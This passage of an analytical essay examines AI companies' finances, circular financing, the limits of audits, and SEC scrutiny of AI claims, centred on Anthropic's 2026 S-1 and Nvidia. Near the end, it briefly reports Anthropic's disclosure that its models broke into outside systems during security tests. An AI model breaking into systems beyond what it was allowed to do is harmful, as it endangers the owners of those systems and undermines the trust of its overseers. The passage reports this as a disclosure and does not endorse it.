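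By June Anthropic had used up less than a tenth of the money it had raised since its founding, and its operations produced $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. Customers have paid most of the bills so far, which is strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic's demand is circular. But that evidence comes from a period when the bills were much smaller than they are going to be.

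OpenAI's finances were more circular in 2025. Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, charged it $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, so investors' money must have covered part of the bill. Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank, also supplied about 9% of OpenAI's revenue.

Some financial links between companies are hard to see in their filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release but wrote only "a customer" in its SEC filing.

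An auditor examines one company at a time, so no audit opinion covers a chain of guarantees and purchases that runs through several companies. In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It did not allege false accounting, and it said that AI investment had supported global growth and that spillovers between markets had been limited so far. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that the Bank put the largest cloud companies' financial exposures at more than $4 trillion, which could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

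The companies defend the arrangements on commercial grounds. Anthropic told investors that selling Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft reaches customers faster than it could alone, but acknowledged that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest. The chipmaker Nvidia has backed AI companies and guaranteed data-centre projects. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was proud of its role but would be far more selective about such deals, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's accounting is focus of US SEC investigation, sources say* (2026).

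A better defence of supplier lending is that chips and buildings have to be ordered a year or more before they earn anything, so somebody has to finance the gap, and a supplier often knows more about the customer's prospects than a bank does. Carmakers have lent to their customers for a century, but they spread their loans over millions of households, while the AI suppliers are lending to a handful of companies that would all get into trouble at the same time.

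### What the opinion doesn't reach

An audit opinion covers past accounts. It does not cover forecasts, such as OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027. It also does not cover adjusted profits or run-rate revenue, which does not appear in any set of accounts. Companies have to show how an adjusted figure differs from the official one, so a reader can undo the adjustment, but no auditor gives an opinion on whether the adjustment was sensible.

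Anthropic also reported "net revenue retention" of 900%, which compares existing customers' spending with what they spent a year before. A group of customers that spent $1 million in one quarter would have spent $9 million in the same quarter a year later. The measure leaves out individual subscribers on fixed-price plans, whose spending can't grow in the same way. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had put Anthropic's figure at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, and noted that three of the five parts of its score for the company depended on disclosures that did not exist yet. The two figures may use different definitions, but the gap illustrates how little an outside analyst knew before the filing. The figure that replaced PitchBook's estimate came from Anthropic itself.

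Long-term commitments are the biggest gap. An auditor can confirm that a contract exists and that the company has described it properly. Under US rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only when it begins. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not begun, mostly for computing. The auditor also has to consider whether the company can keep going, but only for about a year after the date of the accounts, while Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs to 2036.

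Whether those contracts pay off depends on future demand, which nobody can audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that if he were off by one year in his forecast of growth, "then you go bankrupt". A single total for commitments also doesn't show that some are more binding than others. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX's AI division, worth up to $120.5 billion, can end on 90 days' notice once its initial periods finish in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, but Anthropic can leave the Amazon and Google contracts only if the supplier seriously breaks them.

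Strauss and O'Reilly would like AI companies to report the way oil companies do. The SEC makes oil and gas producers state how much they produced, the average price and the average cost of producing a barrel. An AI developer could report how many tokens it processed for customers, the revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted computing capacity has been delivered and is in use. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a token, since each model divides text differently. A token from a large model also costs more to produce than one from a small model, so an average could fall because customers had switched to cheaper products. Investors would still learn more about the leases for computing capacity than they can now.

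In a listed company's annual report, the auditor must normally describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the accounts that were hardest to judge. Cape Fear Advisors notes that an auditor doesn't have to include them in a registration statement. People who bought Anthropic's shares in November therefore had a full audit opinion for 2025, but no description from the auditor of which figures were hardest to judge. The auditor's first list for Anthropic is due in early 2027 and will probably include the value of its convertible notes and the treatment of its leases.

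### Technical claims made to investors

According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in its October filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Such figures matter to investors because they suggest that Anthropic's product works and that the company can grow without hiring many more engineers.

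The share of code that an AI "wrote" depends on how it is counted. Suppose Claude drafts 1,000 lines of code, and an engineer deletes 400 of them and rewrites 100 of the rest. Claude wrote 83% of the 600 lines that survive and 91% of all the lines typed, and it took part in 100% of the contributions. All three figures are accurate, so a company could switch from one to another without lying. The amount of code is also a poor guide to progress. METR's study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, far less than 45 times.

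An auditor has almost no duty to check what a company says outside its accounts. In an annual report, US standards require the auditor to read the text around the accounts and consider whether it conflicts with them, but not to verify it. In a registration statement, the duty is mostly confined to the accounts. The auditor must look for later events that affect them and make sure the company doesn't use the auditor's name to suggest a wider check than took place.

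Banks that sell the shares usually also ask the auditor for a "comfort letter", in which the auditor traces chosen figures in the prospectus back to the company's accounting records. Investors never see the letter. Auditors normally limit it to figures that come from those records, so it would not normally cover Anthropic's 90% figure, which comes from engineering logs.

Exaggeration is legally riskiest in a registration statement, because buyers who sue don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A claim about what happened in September is a statement of fact, so it doesn't get the protection that courts give to sincere opinions. Forecasts usually get some legal protection too, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. The banks that sold Anthropic's shares could also be held liable, so somebody outside Anthropic probably asked how it arrived at the 90%,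 but nobody has published an answer.

Even here, a company is liable only if the falsehood is material, and a shareholder would struggle to show that a figure of 80% instead of 90% would have changed anyone's mind. The company can also reduce what it owes by proving that the share price fell for some other reason.

Companies are held to a lower standard outside a registration statement, where a shareholder who sues over a misleading blog post or product launch generally has to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless. Companies have some choice over which standard applies. In November, Nvidia "furnished" its quarterly results to the SEC in a press release and delayed the formal report. Shareholders can't use one of the main liability provisions against furnished results, and senior officers don't have to certify them, according to Protos' *Nvidia touts 'record' quarter despite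 major red flags*. Many companies furnish a press release first, but Nvidia had filed the formal report within a day in each of the previous nine quarters. Nvidia attributed the delay to a review by a board committee, according to Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia*.

### The SEC's cases on false AI claims

KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) defines "AI-washing" as using AI buzzwords to make a business sound more advanced or less risky than it is. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false or misleading statements about how they used AI. Their combined settlement of $400,000, reported in Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), was about what Anthropic took in every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

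In January 2025 the SEC brought its first case against a listed company over claims about AI. The company, Presto Automation, sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that people handled most of the orders that Presto said needed no human help. Presto settled without paying a fine.

All three were small companies, and the SEC could show that their claims were false without settling any hard question about AI. It only had to establish whether people were taking the orders. A frontier developer's claims are harder to disprove, because the technology exists and the dispute would be about degree. An SEC lawyer challenging "over 90%" would first have to establish what the company was counting.

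The SEC's interest has since moved from AI companies' technical claims to their finances. On 30 October 2026 its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said that it was examining AI companies' disclosures, and that if companies failed to make accurate ones, "then enforcement will be present" (CNA's *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects the next cases to be about whether revenue will last, who finances whom and what a company has promised to buy. The SEC has set up a unit for accounting cases and is investigating Nvidia's accounting, people briefed on the matter told Reuters. Many investigations end without a case.

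It is uncertain how much the agency will do. In its 2026 financial year it brought 348 enforcement actions and obtained about $1.1 billion, a continued decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The year before, it brought 56 actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries, only four of them after the change of administration in January 2025. The enforcement division has had three heads in twelve months, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its leaders say they prefer quality to quantity. WilmerHale warns clients not to read lower numbers as lower risk, though a law firm that defends companies has reason to give that warning in any year.

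SEC staff can also act without suing. In 2025 they used routine reviews of company reports to question what companies wrote about AI, according to Donohue, a lawyer at Hunton. These reviews probably do more good per hour of work than a lawsuit, since a company can fix a vague sentence in a week.

### More careful, or only more guarded?

A company can reduce the risk of a lawsuit by checking and correcting its claims, by surrounding unchanged claims with warnings, or by no longer making claims that anyone could test. Investors learn more only when the company checks and corrects its claims.

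Some early signs suggest that companies are becoming more guarded in their claims about AI. After the first AI-washing settlements, the lending company Upstart mentioned the SEC's enforcement in its annual report, and Intelligize's *SEC’s AI Stance Holds Steady Under New Leadership* treats this as a sign that the warnings were working. This is weak evidence, because a paragraph about the risk of being accused of AI-washing gives shareholders no new information about the company's AI.

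The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 fill about 94 pages, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's founders have spoken much more bluntly elsewhere. The company had been similarly guarded in August, in its public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research.

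But the filing also contains facts that a company would have left out if it could. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who turned out to be breaking its usage policies, Nolan reported, and it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had already made the break-ins public, but the revenue figure was new. It amounts to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in nine months, which is awkward for a company that sells itself on safety. Anthropic probably included it because it could have been sued for leaving it out.

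In 2025, Nvidia began reporting sales by customers' headquarters instead of billing location. That removed Singapore from its breakdown while sales billed there were rising to almost half of its revenue, according to the Financial Times' reading of its accounts. The new method is defensible, and Nvidia said it gave a better picture of where its customers were. The change also made it harder for investors to ask why so many chips were going through Singapore, at a time when the US government was investigating whether some of them ended up in China.

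On this evidence, the threat of liability seems to be better at making companies disclose bad news than at making them support their good news with evidence. I would not put much weight on this, because the sample is small and Anthropic has been a listed company for less than three weeks.

Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, will be a better test. If Anthropic repeats the 90% figure and explains how it counts a line of code, that will be a sign of care. Dropping the figure and lengthening the risk factors would suggest that legal caution led to the change.
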